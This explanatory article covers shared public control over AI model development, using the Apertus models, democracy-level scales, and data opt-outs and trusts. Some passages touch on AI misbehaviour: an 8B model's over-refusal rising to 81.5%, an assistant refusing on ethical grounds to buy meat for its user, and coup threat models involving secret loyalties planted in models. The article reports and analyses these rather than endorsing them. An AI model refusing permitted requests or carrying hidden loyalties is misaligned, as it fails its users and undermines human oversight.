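# Distributed Stakeholder Control over AI Model Development

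## Who decides how an AI model is built

Distributed stakeholder control over AI model development means sharing the decisions that shape an AI model with people outside the organisation that trains it. At present, a small group usually makes these decisions. A model's stakeholders are everyone who builds it, uses it, supplies data to it, invests in it or is affected by it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) divides development into a series of decisions, from authorising a project to adjusting the finished system, and argues that people other than the developer have a legitimate interest in every one. The paper excludes the developer from its own definition of stakeholders because the developer has the final say over what the system does.

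Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating input with control. Input is views or data that a developer may take into account or ignore. Control is the power to make or block decisions in a way that binds the developer. Most public involvement in AI so far has been input. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which expert institutions define the problem, choose the measures of success and control updates, while the public gives feedback without any right to decide.

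### One model from start to finish

Apertus, a family of language models from Swiss public institutions, is a convenient case study because its developers have published the data, the code and much of their reasoning. Few commercial developers disclose nearly as much. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes version 1.0, which came in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes its successor.

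The first decision is whether to build the model at all. Bachmann and colleagues propose letting stakeholders attach conditions to this decision. For example, people might accept a program that filters job applications only if its bias stays below an agreed level, and that limit would bind the developer from the start. The lead institutions made this decision for Apertus. Other scientists also use these institutions' supercomputer, so they have an interest in how much of it one project takes. The team later trained the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 on half the planned amount of data to free computing time for the next Apertus project.

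The developer's staff normally choose the training data, though the choice also matters to the people who wrote the text, anyone whose personal details are in it and speakers of languages it may leave out. The Apertus team reserved about 40% of the first version's data for languages other than English. It also applied website owners' opt-outs to text collected years earlier, which is unusual. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to collect some or all of a site. The team collected these files as they stood in January 2025 and removed the blocked material from every crawl back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed 8% of the English tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and 4% of the multilingual ones.

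An owner who opts out in this way has something close to control, but only over their own pages. The team wrote the rule, which treats a site as usable if no robots.txt file is available. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues chose to exclude known opt-outs, which removed roughly 2% of the material. Admitting only domains in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

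Annotators label each example with a judgement, while the developer picks the categories and settles disagreements. One important label for Apertus 1.0 was whether a question was ideologically controversial, because controversial and ordinary questions went through different training. Qwen3-32B, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the questions. The team tested it against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, and it matched them 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items. With agreement that low, the choice of annotators probably affects the result, and people outside these two Swiss universities might well have labelled the questions differently.

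The next choice is the objective, meaning what developers train the model to do well. It is expressed as a reward, a set of principles or a specification. The objective of early training, predicting the next token, is fairly uncontroversial. Disputes about values mostly concern fine-tuning, the further training that changes a trained model's behaviour. Two methods come up often.

Preference feedback consists of people's rankings or ratings of model answers. Typically a worker sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices and uses its predictions as the reward in training the main model. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the raters are usually crowd workers or contractors who work to a quality standard set by the development team. The Apertus 1.5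 team used an AI judge instead. In one stage, 24 models wrote answers and a separate Qwen model scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team paired the best answer to each question with the worst and trained the 70B model to favour the best. Any human preferences in this process enter indirectly, through the judge's own training.

The other method is a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer a model. Apertus's constitution, called the Swiss AI Charter, has 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. For version 1.0, the team gave Qwen3-32B the charter, a question and a candidate answer, and had it rate the answer from 1 to 9. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B assigns to each. For example, a 60% probability of a 7 and a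 40% probability of an 8 give a score of 7.4. Training then favours answers that rank high against a sample of Apertus's own answers.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote the charter first and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. They report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. With those included, about 91% of answers were favourable. That is strong support, but few people will object to accuracy or courtesy, and it is harder to decide which article should give way when two conflict. Respondents ranked the articles by importance, which helps a little, but they could not add or remove articles in either survey task.

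Engineers later made technical choices that traded how closely the models follow the charter against capability, and they made them by looking at benchmarks. Version 1.5 has an extra stage in which a judge reads an answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow it better, and the main model learns to answer as if it had received the advice. When the model criticised its own answers, it followed the charter more closely than with an outside judge (a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%) but lost about 3% on mathematics, so the team chose the outside judge. On the 70B model the whole stage seemed to damage mathematics, so the team dropped it from the release, and only afterwards traced the damage to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens. The practical loss was small, because a repaired run raised the charter score by only 2.4%, and preference training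 had already raised it by 21.3 points.

*Participatory AI* (2025) finds that researchers mostly chose the model architecture, training procedure and objective themselves, even where users had a substantial role in defining the problem and designing the interface. Education was a partial exception, since students' annotations directly shaped how the model specialised.

Evaluation is the last chance to stop a model before release. Xu and colleagues put every candidate through a manual safety review, in which a single likely and serious danger could block publication. They also tested copies with the refusals removed, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Outside safety testers had early access, and 15 other organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use. The outsiders found problems that internal testing had missed, but Xu and colleagues describe the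 blocking review as their own. Users also have an interest in a model that is not too cautious. The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during alignment on a test of requests that resemble harmful ones, some of which a model may reasonably decline, and the team released the model after acknowledging the problem.

Decisions about a model continue after it is deployed. A model update is a change to a deployed model's weights or rules, including the decision to release that change. Operators can also alter a model's behaviour without retraining it, by changing the documents it looks up or its standing instructions. When users of Apertus 1.0 reported that it broke down in long conversations, the team added an automatic test for repetitive text. *To be truly participative* warns that communities often have no more influence than this after launch, because they help with the design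 but control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring and maintenance out of their scheme as a matter for larger-scale governance. That omission matters because a vote on an update is worth little if nobody can tell whether the developer carried it out. Verifiable training, a set of methods for proving that a developer trained a model on stated data by a stated procedure, addresses part of this problem.

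Metagov, a community that works on collective governance, divides AI into layers and lists strategies for each one, according to the extract in The Living Library's *Collective Governance for AI*. The strategies come from existing projects and could make those in power accountable to the people they affect. Metagov counts a wide range of activities as governance, including electing board members, organising a union and holding a potluck. This range helps people find places to apply pressure, but many of these activities leave the developer free to refuse what they ask for.

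### Open weights and distributed training

Open weights and distributed training are both possible without shared control. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Distributed training means training one model on computers in many places, whoever makes the decisions. If a company trains a model in its own data centre, asks nobody's opinion and posts the weights online, the model has open weights but involved no outside input, outside control or distributed training. Apertus 1.5 has open weights and its makers took some input, but they made the decisions themselves and trained it on a single supercomputer.

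With open weights, someone who disagrees with a principle in the charter can see what to change and retrain the model, as Xu and colleagues note. This is realistic for the charter, because the final charter stage of the 8B model took two hours on 128 graphics processors, or about 256 processor-hours. A group that objects to the data would need far more computing, since the main stages of additional training that turned version 1.0 into 1.5 took roughly 225,000 processor-hours at the same model size. In both cases, retraining produces a separate model and leaves the original unchanged.

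### From advice to binding decisions

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) turns the distinction between input and control into a scale, called the Democracy Levels. The levels measure how much power over a given kind of decision has passed from a single authority, such as a company, to a democratic process. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

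| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, when the company asks | The company interprets recommendations and writes the rules |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the rules unless it amends or vetoes them on terms fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company adopts the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed remit |
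| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever an agreed condition arises | A planned model release, for example, sets off a new process |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | The public system controls what sets off a revision, under checks and balances |

L1 is input, control in the full sense begins at L3, and L2 lies between them. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. In that 2023 exercise, the AI company Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and evaluate principles for a model, then removed duplicates and slightly altered the results before training on them. With the same work from participants, the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them, and L3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt the outcome.

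An organisation can sit at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation of posts, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts but at L1 when it gives opinions on general policy, which are only advisory. The level also doesn't show whether a body represents the public, which Meta did not design the board to do. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately how representative and well informed a process is, whether the authority can bind itself to the result and whether the public trusts it. Moving up the scale with a poor process can bind everyone to a bad decision.

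Suresh and colleagues use a different scale, which rises from consultation to inclusion, collaboration and finally ownership. They put preference feedback at the bottom. Public rule-writing ranks somewhat higher, but participants still have little say over whether a developer builds the model or what other data goes into it.

For any scheme, it helps to ask who takes part, what they can decide and who can overrule them. In the Apertus survey, 163 Swiss residents from an online panel and a university laboratory took part. They could approve or disapprove of articles that the team had already drafted, and the team could overrule them by not acting on their responses. When participants disagree, what they can decide also depends on how the organisers combine their views. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Some organisers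 instead look for group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree with a statement.

Blockchain projects promise that nobody can overrule the participants, which is an unusual answer to the third question. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it at will, and tokens are units that people hold and trade on it. Web3 refers to online services that use blockchains and tokens and are meant to run without a central operator. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by voting under rules written in blockchain programs. Under token-weighted voting, each person's influence is proportional to the tokens they hold, while under quadratic voting it grows with the square root of the tokens they spend. Members may also gain influence by locking up tokens as a stake, which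 they can sometimes forfeit for misconduct. Such systems have to guard against Sybil attacks, in which one participant gains extra influence by posing as many. A blockchain program can move tokens by itself once a vote has passed, but a vote to retrain a model still depends on somebody with the computers and data to do it.

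## Arguments for and against sharing control

Sharing control takes time and money and limits a developer's freedom of action, and a developer who only wants to know what outsiders think can run a survey. Supporters of shared control therefore have to explain why outsiders should be able to bind the developer instead of advising it. They argue that affected people know of harms that developers miss, that diverse groups catch more errors, that a fair procedure makes contested values legitimate, and that dispersed power is harder to misuse.

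Many people are unhappy with the present arrangement. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions without political accountability, and cites a finding that 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation. None of this is a demand for shared control over development, and ordinary regulation might satisfy most of these people.

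### Knowledge that developers lack

The inclusion argument is that the people an AI system affects should share in decisions about it because they know the circumstances in which it is used, and developers mostly don't. Many of a system's harms depend on those circumstances, so developers who don't know them will build systems that fail these people. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) draws on the history of participation in fields such as international development, where projects that relied only on the views of experts or elites tended to fail.

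Critics reply that most people lack the expertise to make technical decisions. Few hospital patients, for example, could choose a model architecture. *The urban right to AI* answers that residents need power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. Bachmann and colleagues add that advocacy groups or regulators with technical staff could represent the public on specialised choices. This division of labour is sensible, but technical choices can't always be separated from choices about values. The Apertus team made both kinds of choice when it dropped a stage of charter training because the stage seemed to damage the model's mathematical ability.

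Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, objects that broad participation uses so many resources that it leads to injustices, and that it has moral blind spots. Birhane and colleagues favour participation, but some of their points support this objection. They note that an invitation never reaches everyone and typically misses the worst-off, including people with low literacy or no free time. The inclusion argument relies on exactly these people's knowledge. Payment and outreach would help but cost money, and *The urban right to AI* argues that critics should compare that cost with the damage a harmful deployment would do.

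Even if these replies succeed, they mostly support giving stakeholders input rather than control, because a developer who lacks knowledge can ask for it and then decide alone. The case for control also depends on the claim that developers will disregard what they hear when acting on it is expensive.

A fair amount of past experience supports that extra premise. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". For example, a city may require a public workshop before it approves a building project, but the workshop can become a performance if the experts ignore what participants recommend. The paper also treats unpaid work that people do without noticing as participation, such as producing the movement data that Google Maps uses to predict traffic. Birhane and colleagues cite the British Empire, which in the 1920s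 enforced colonial rule through the authority of local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. Sloane and colleagues would prefer long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that commercial developers can sustain them.

There is little evidence that participation improves the product. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) cites Anthropic's exercise with about 1,000 Americans, which produced a model less biased in some areas. Birhane and colleagues say that many benefits, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. This is plausible, but it means a successful project and a failed one can look alike for years.

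### More people, fewer errors

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the version of the error-correction argument based on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that a question has a right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time and a vote among 101 people about 98%, so on these premises a large group should decide.

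The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, which is a demanding condition. If the same misleading news story leads every voter astray in 30% of cases, the majority will be wrong in at least those cases, however many people vote. Diversity helps because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. However, Steingrüber and Baum note that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. They also see a tension in applying it to values, because it assumes that a correct answer exists, while supporters of a vote often start by doubting that.

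It takes only one person to find a fault in a model. If each tester has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent testers will notice it. Outside testers of Apertus 1.5 found problems that the team had missed. This is a good reason to let many kinds of people test a model, although open access also lets in people who want to poison the data or pose as many participants.

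Outside experts' ability to find faults in a model is a reason to give them control only if developers leave known faults in place. In red teaming, outside experts attack a model to expose its weaknesses, but Suresh and colleagues observe that the development team still decides what to change afterwards. A right to delay release until the developer has fixed a serious fault would let testers keep that fault out of the released model without giving them a say in anything else.

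### Legitimacy when values conflict

Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses, on ethical grounds, to buy meat for its user. The argument from legitimacy runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which values are correct.
2. A model's rules can stop users from doing what they want, so whoever writes the rules has power over users.
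3. Using that power on people who reject the values behind it requires a justification.
4. Where proof is unavailable, a fair procedure that includes everyone affected can supply the justification.
5. Everyone affected should therefore have a share in writing the rules.

The training method doesn't determine who shares control over a model. A developer can use the same method to train a model on a constitution from a panel of philosophers or from a public vote.

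Steingrüber and Baum argue that a fair procedure needs rules of its own, such as equal votes, which some people may reasonably reject. They add that people who disagree deeply may agree only on platitudes, leaving somebody to decide the details without a mandate. The near-unanimous approval of the Swiss AI Charter looks a little like agreement on platitudes.

Experts might also be able to justify their choices without a vote. One method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each moral theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose experts give a 70% probability to a theory on which buying the meat scores +1 and a 30% probability to one on which it scores −10, and refusing scores 0 on both. Buying then has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the assistant should refuse. The method is coherent, but a user who accepts the first theory will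 hardly feel less coerced after seeing the calculation. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, makes a different objection to rule by experts, that it denies a people the chance to achieve something moral together.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that having a say matters apart from its results, because developers treat people as equals by listening to them. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues on an algorithm that divided goods among a group. Letting the group discuss and change the division made people think the algorithm was fairer, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm didn't have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that people valued the chance to speak, but accept that participants may just have realised that the division was already the best available.

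These groups had real control over the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show that advice alone would have had the same effect. It does suggest that companies might be tempted to increase people's sense of fairness without sharing control, if that sense can rise while the outcome stays the same.

Himmelreich argues that AI governance doesn't face the demand for legitimacy that supporters say participation meets, and that participation duplicates existing institutions. He would make public administration more democratic instead. Birhane and colleagues partly agree, arguing that a company's participation exercise can't replace democratic politics because participants have only what the company grants them, while citizens have rights that decision-makers must answer to. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratization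 against eight common objections that they regard as misconceptions, but accept that it may have drawbacks.

The objection about duplication is strongest where governments regulate AI effectively. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) accuses the US federal administration of reversing earlier progress on AI testing. A more democratic administration would help only if it also chose to act.

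### Dispersing power

Seizing power in a country normally requires the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do their work could remove this check. The paper's concerns are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into a model, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a related argument. Oil revenue lets some rulers ignore their citizens, and Drago and Laine expect AI labour to have a similar effect on the powerful, who would "lose their incentives to invest in people". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to the essays, proposes governing through citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot.

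One argument for shared control is that if AI removes the need for other people's cooperation, the rules for building and using it should restore that need. For example, a secret loyalty is harder to insert into a model when several independent parties must inspect the training process and approve each update. Of the four arguments, this one most clearly requires control rather than advice, because advice doesn't restrain a leader who intends to ignore it.

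Dispersed control could also make a dangerous model harder to stop. If shutting down a service requires a vote, the harm continues until the vote is over. Releasing the weights is worse in this respect, since a developer can withdraw its own service but can't recall copies other people have downloaded. Suresh and colleagues accept that community-controlled infrastructure may help bad actors fine-tune models for abuse.

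Different rules for releasing and suspending a model would ease much of this conflict. For instance, a project could require four of five independent bodies to approve a release but let any one of them suspend it. A single body might then suspend a model for bad reasons, so a suspension could lapse unless others confirmed it within a few days. Each body could also blame the rest when a model they had all approved went wrong, which is a reason to publish each body's vote and its reasons.

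Shared control works only while the model's weights stay somewhere the governing bodies can enforce their decisions. Sharing decisions about a model is therefore quite different from handing out copies of it, though people call both "democratization". *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that if a democratic process would restrict access to a model, that choice takes precedence over wider access.

### Speed and the pace of development

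Public deliberation is slower than AI development. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of people studies a question and makes recommendations, usually meets over an extended period. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, answers this objection by dividing the work. An assembly decides in advance what society values, how much risk it will bear and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists diagnose incidents, and officials respond within those limits. An assembly later reviews whether they acted legitimately. This deals with most of the objection if the limits are specific enough to apply in a crisis and somebody can enforce them.

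In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want an assembly to address the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that such agreement is enough, because each company fears that its rivals will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

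They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if they doubt that the others will stay. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab gets 3 if every lab slows down, 2 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while another lab races. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the lab thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will slow down. If it has five rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 92% confident that each one will slow down.

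Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need reassurance, which requires verification and a witness they all find credible. Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace. But if the labs hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, the results won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

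The proposal depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown. If a lab or country expects to gain more by racing while others hold back, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the others do, and assurances that others will slow down make it more tempting. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that at least one important player expects to gain more by racing. An independent assembly would be more credible, but it would rely on companies and governments to act on its conclusions.

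Landemore's other plan of 2026 is faster and broader. It begins with a worldwide consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which could produce draft principles within months. Participants would then revise the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global one. The idea of a global assembly goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

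Landemore concedes that the chatbot stage would have limited legitimacy. One reason is that the models that summarise people's answers have values of their own. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often had more extreme values than the average respondent. The final document would also be unenforceable in court, much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though it would carry some moral weight as input.

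An earlier proposal by Landemore and Tasioulas would go much further. They proposed that a global citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to an article published by Democracy Without Borders. An assembly that took over the board's powers would have control.

### Why general-purpose models make participation harder

Most research on participation in machine learning concerns small systems with a known purpose and known users. A foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt for many tasks, has neither. Suresh and colleagues argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much affected communities can shape such a model directly.

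Corporate ownership of the models is one cause of the limit on stakeholder participation. Companies exist mainly to protect shareholders' interests, and they have little reason to share decisions with communities they aren't legally liable for harming. Public ownership wouldn't remove the limit, because a foundation model would still have to work nearly everywhere, and people know much more about their own circumstances than about hypothetical ones. A teacher can say what might go wrong with an AI tutor in their classroom, but Suresh and colleagues doubt the value of asking that teacher whether a model should put respectfulness above clear intentions.

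Sloane and colleagues also argue that consultation in one place loses its value as a product spreads to others, and that repeating it in each new setting adds costs the business expects to avoid. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) accepts that democratic control may be possible for small, specialised systems but calls it illusory for large language models because of the effort needed to build them.

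Suresh and colleagues propose a remedy with three layers. The foundation is the general model. Above it is a "subfloor" for one field, such as healthcare, where non-profits, unions or local governments maintain shared data, audits and rules. The "surface" is a particular use, such as one hospital's software for transcribing appointments. In this example, patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and identify dangerous errors. Black midwives, for instance, could advise on risks in maternal care. Each hospital could then use that work when deciding whether to adopt the software at all, without repeating the audit.

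In a second example, news publishers and writers bargain jointly over the use of their work as training data, because a single writer has too little leverage. In a third, cardholders report payments that a fraud detector wrongly declined, and working groups turn the reports into guidance for financial firms. All three cases are hypothetical, but Suresh and colleagues based them on existing organisations and discussions with experts.

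The layers give people real control over whether and how an institution uses a model, but much less over the underlying model, whose defects a fine-tuned version inherits. Publishers are the exception because they own something the developer wants. Patients and cardholders would have to rely on persuasion or regulation.

Layers also make responsibility harder to assign. Suresh and colleagues compare the foundation developer to an app store that sets rules for the apps it carries, and find no settled answer about who is responsible when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves. They also acknowledge that a subfloor with a very broad remit could become as centralised as the foundation, that powerful organisations could use participation for their own ends, and that the work could fall on people who already have too little time and power.

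### Leaving instead of voting

Steingrüber and Baum point to another answer to the legitimacy problem. The assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another one, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. With open-weight models, any group able to retrain one can also make its own alternative.

How much this is worth depends on what people lose by leaving, which in late 2026 is fairly little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*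 (October 2026).

Some people still can't switch models, such as a job applicant whose application is sorted by an employer's model. Suresh and colleagues note that few institutions have the resources to deploy a foundation model, so most users would need a company to host the alternative for them. Switching also remains an option only as long as developers keep releasing competitive weights, and users have no vote on whether they do.

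The short gap between closed and open-weight models also means that if a closed developer holds back a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may offer something similar within months, and nobody will be able to recall that model. Switching to another model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a vote on how an assistant treats its own user, but a poor one when a model's effects fall mainly on other people.

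### What would count as evidence

Each argument has consequences that someone could check, at least in principle.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Models that affected people help to control harm them less than similar models whose developers only consulted them | Consultation works equally well, or participants find only harms that developers already knew about |
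| Error correction | Mixed groups find faults that equally large expert groups miss, and developers fix more of them when outsiders can delay a release | Experts find the same faults, or developers fix them just as often without compulsion |
| Legitimacy | People on the losing side accept a shared decision more readily than a developer's, even after learning how much influence they had | Acceptance disappears once people learn how little they could change |
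| Dispersed power | Outside bodies block changes that a developer's leaders wanted, without slowing emergency shutdowns | Leaders always get their way, or shared control delays an urgent shutdown |
| Leaving as a substitute | Users who object to a model's rules switch at little cost, or developers change the rules to keep them | Users object but stay because switching costs too much |

Properly testing the claims about inclusion and error correction would require building two models that differ only in who made the decisions, which is expensive. The claim about dispersed power is also hard to test, because a body that has never blocked anything may have deterred abuse or may have no real power, and its voting record alone won't show which.

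## Community control over training data

People outside a company can rarely stop it from building a model, but they sometimes hold data it needs, which gives them bargaining power. They lose most of that power once training is over. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly in response to each example, so nobody can find one person's contribution in the finished model and delete it.

In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) divide control over creative work into storage, circulation and learning. Storage covers where the files are kept and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which they are shared, including attribution, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model on the files and who then holds, adapts and shares that model. After examining artists' trusts, cooperatives and consent schemes, they conclude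 that creators have established control over storage and circulation but that this control stops at learning, where creators can consent to training but have little say over the model afterward.

The paper draws on a few arts projects, so it can't show how common this is, but the law leaves a similar gap. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) points out that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, governs machine-learning systems only when their training or use involves personal data. A community could consent to training and then have no rights over a model that reveals nothing about any identifiable person.

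How much a community can refuse depends on its method and on when it acts.

| Method | What the community can refuse before training | What it can no longer refuse once a model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Use of its own files, if it hears about the project in time | What the model has already learned from them |
| Licence | Use by anyone who rejects the terms | Use by people who ignore the terms, unless a court will enforce them |
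| Data trust or cooperative | Any deal for the shared collection that members dislike | Uses of the model that the contract left open |
| Community-run collection | All outside use of the data | Use of any data or model that the community has published |
| Federated learning | Taking part in a round of training | The effect of updates it has already sent |
| Separate modules | Handing over a module | Use of the module by anyone who keeps a copy |

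### Opting out of BigCode

BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, trained the StarCoder models to write code. Its dataset, The Stack, came from public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. BigCode kept only repositories with permissive open-source licences, which allow wide reuse. In *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) accept that such a licence isn't quite consent to training, because many programmers chose their licences before code-writing models existed. BigCode therefore let repository owners opt out.

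In the first version of the process, according to *The Stack* (2022), owners filled in a form, waited for an invitation to a private repository and posted their request there. BigCode then checked each request by hand. BigCode later cut the process to two clicks. A tool called "Am I in The Stack" shows owners which of their repositories are in the dataset and sends the request through their GitHub account, which also proves who they are.

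Very few people used BigCode's opt-out process. *SantaCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's first model, reports nine requests before the cut-off of 31 October 2022. They covered 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. By the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For the next generation of models, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports removals for 91 users and organisations, covering 1,561 repositories and 22,066 files. The dataset had about 654 million files, so the opt-outs removed roughly 0.003% of it.

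The low number of opt-outs from The Stack is weak evidence of consent, because few people use opt-outs even on sensitive subjects. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024) finds that only 2.74% of England's population had used the national opt-out for health data by March 2019. Many programmers probably never heard of The Stack. There is some evidence of consent from the 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, whom BigCode's organisers interviewed or met in workshops. None of the interviewees wanted to opt out, and they liked knowing what was in the dataset and having the choice. But some of the programmers who did opt out told BigCode that it should have asked permission first, and others objected to unpaid use of their work. An opt-in scheme would show how many programmers actively agree, though it would also leave out everyone who doesn't care either way.

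An owner's veto over the use of their code is incomplete. Anyone may copy permissively licensed code into another repository, and the original author's request doesn't cover that copy. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms require them to switch to the latest version, but BigCode relies on them to do so. A request that arrives after training affects only later datasets, and Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge.

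BigCode itself made other decisions, and programmers whose code trained StarCoder had no vote on the model's licence or release. BigCode's 675 participants could join working groups and help make decisions there, but the project admitted people with a professional research background, and its steering committee decided when a group couldn't agree.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Some artists pool their data so they can bargain together. In a data trust, stewards manage data under agreed terms on behalf of the people who supplied it. In a data cooperative, those people own the organisation as members. Some blockchain projects let token holders make the decisions about a data pool, though they may not have supplied any of the data.

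The TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative, despite its name. It grew out of a gallery that dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive and holds backups for others. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the system, and a commission on sales goes back to them each year. They can withdraw a work from the archive at any time, but Perry and colleagues note that they have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model.

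Fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset specifically for AI as part of the Choral Data Trust, a project of the London arts institution Serpentine. The trust appointed a data steward and worked out rules with legal advisers. Outside partners then trained models on the recordings for an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The choirs consented to this, but they don't decide who may adapt the models or what happens to them after the exhibition.

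A trust could bargain for more than this. In return for access to the recordings, the choirs might have required a vote before each new use of the models, or the deletion of the models when the exhibition closed. The partners might have refused, but the choirs would have had more leverage before granting access than they have now. The alternatives to a contract are weaker. Fairly Trained, a certification scheme, checks whether a developer licensed its training data, but only after the model has been trained. Creative Commons' CC Signals lets people ask that any model trained on their work be open, but developers can ignore the request.

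Running a trust also takes work. Perry and colleagues warn that if nobody pays for this work, the people who can afford to do it unpaid will end up with most of the influence.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

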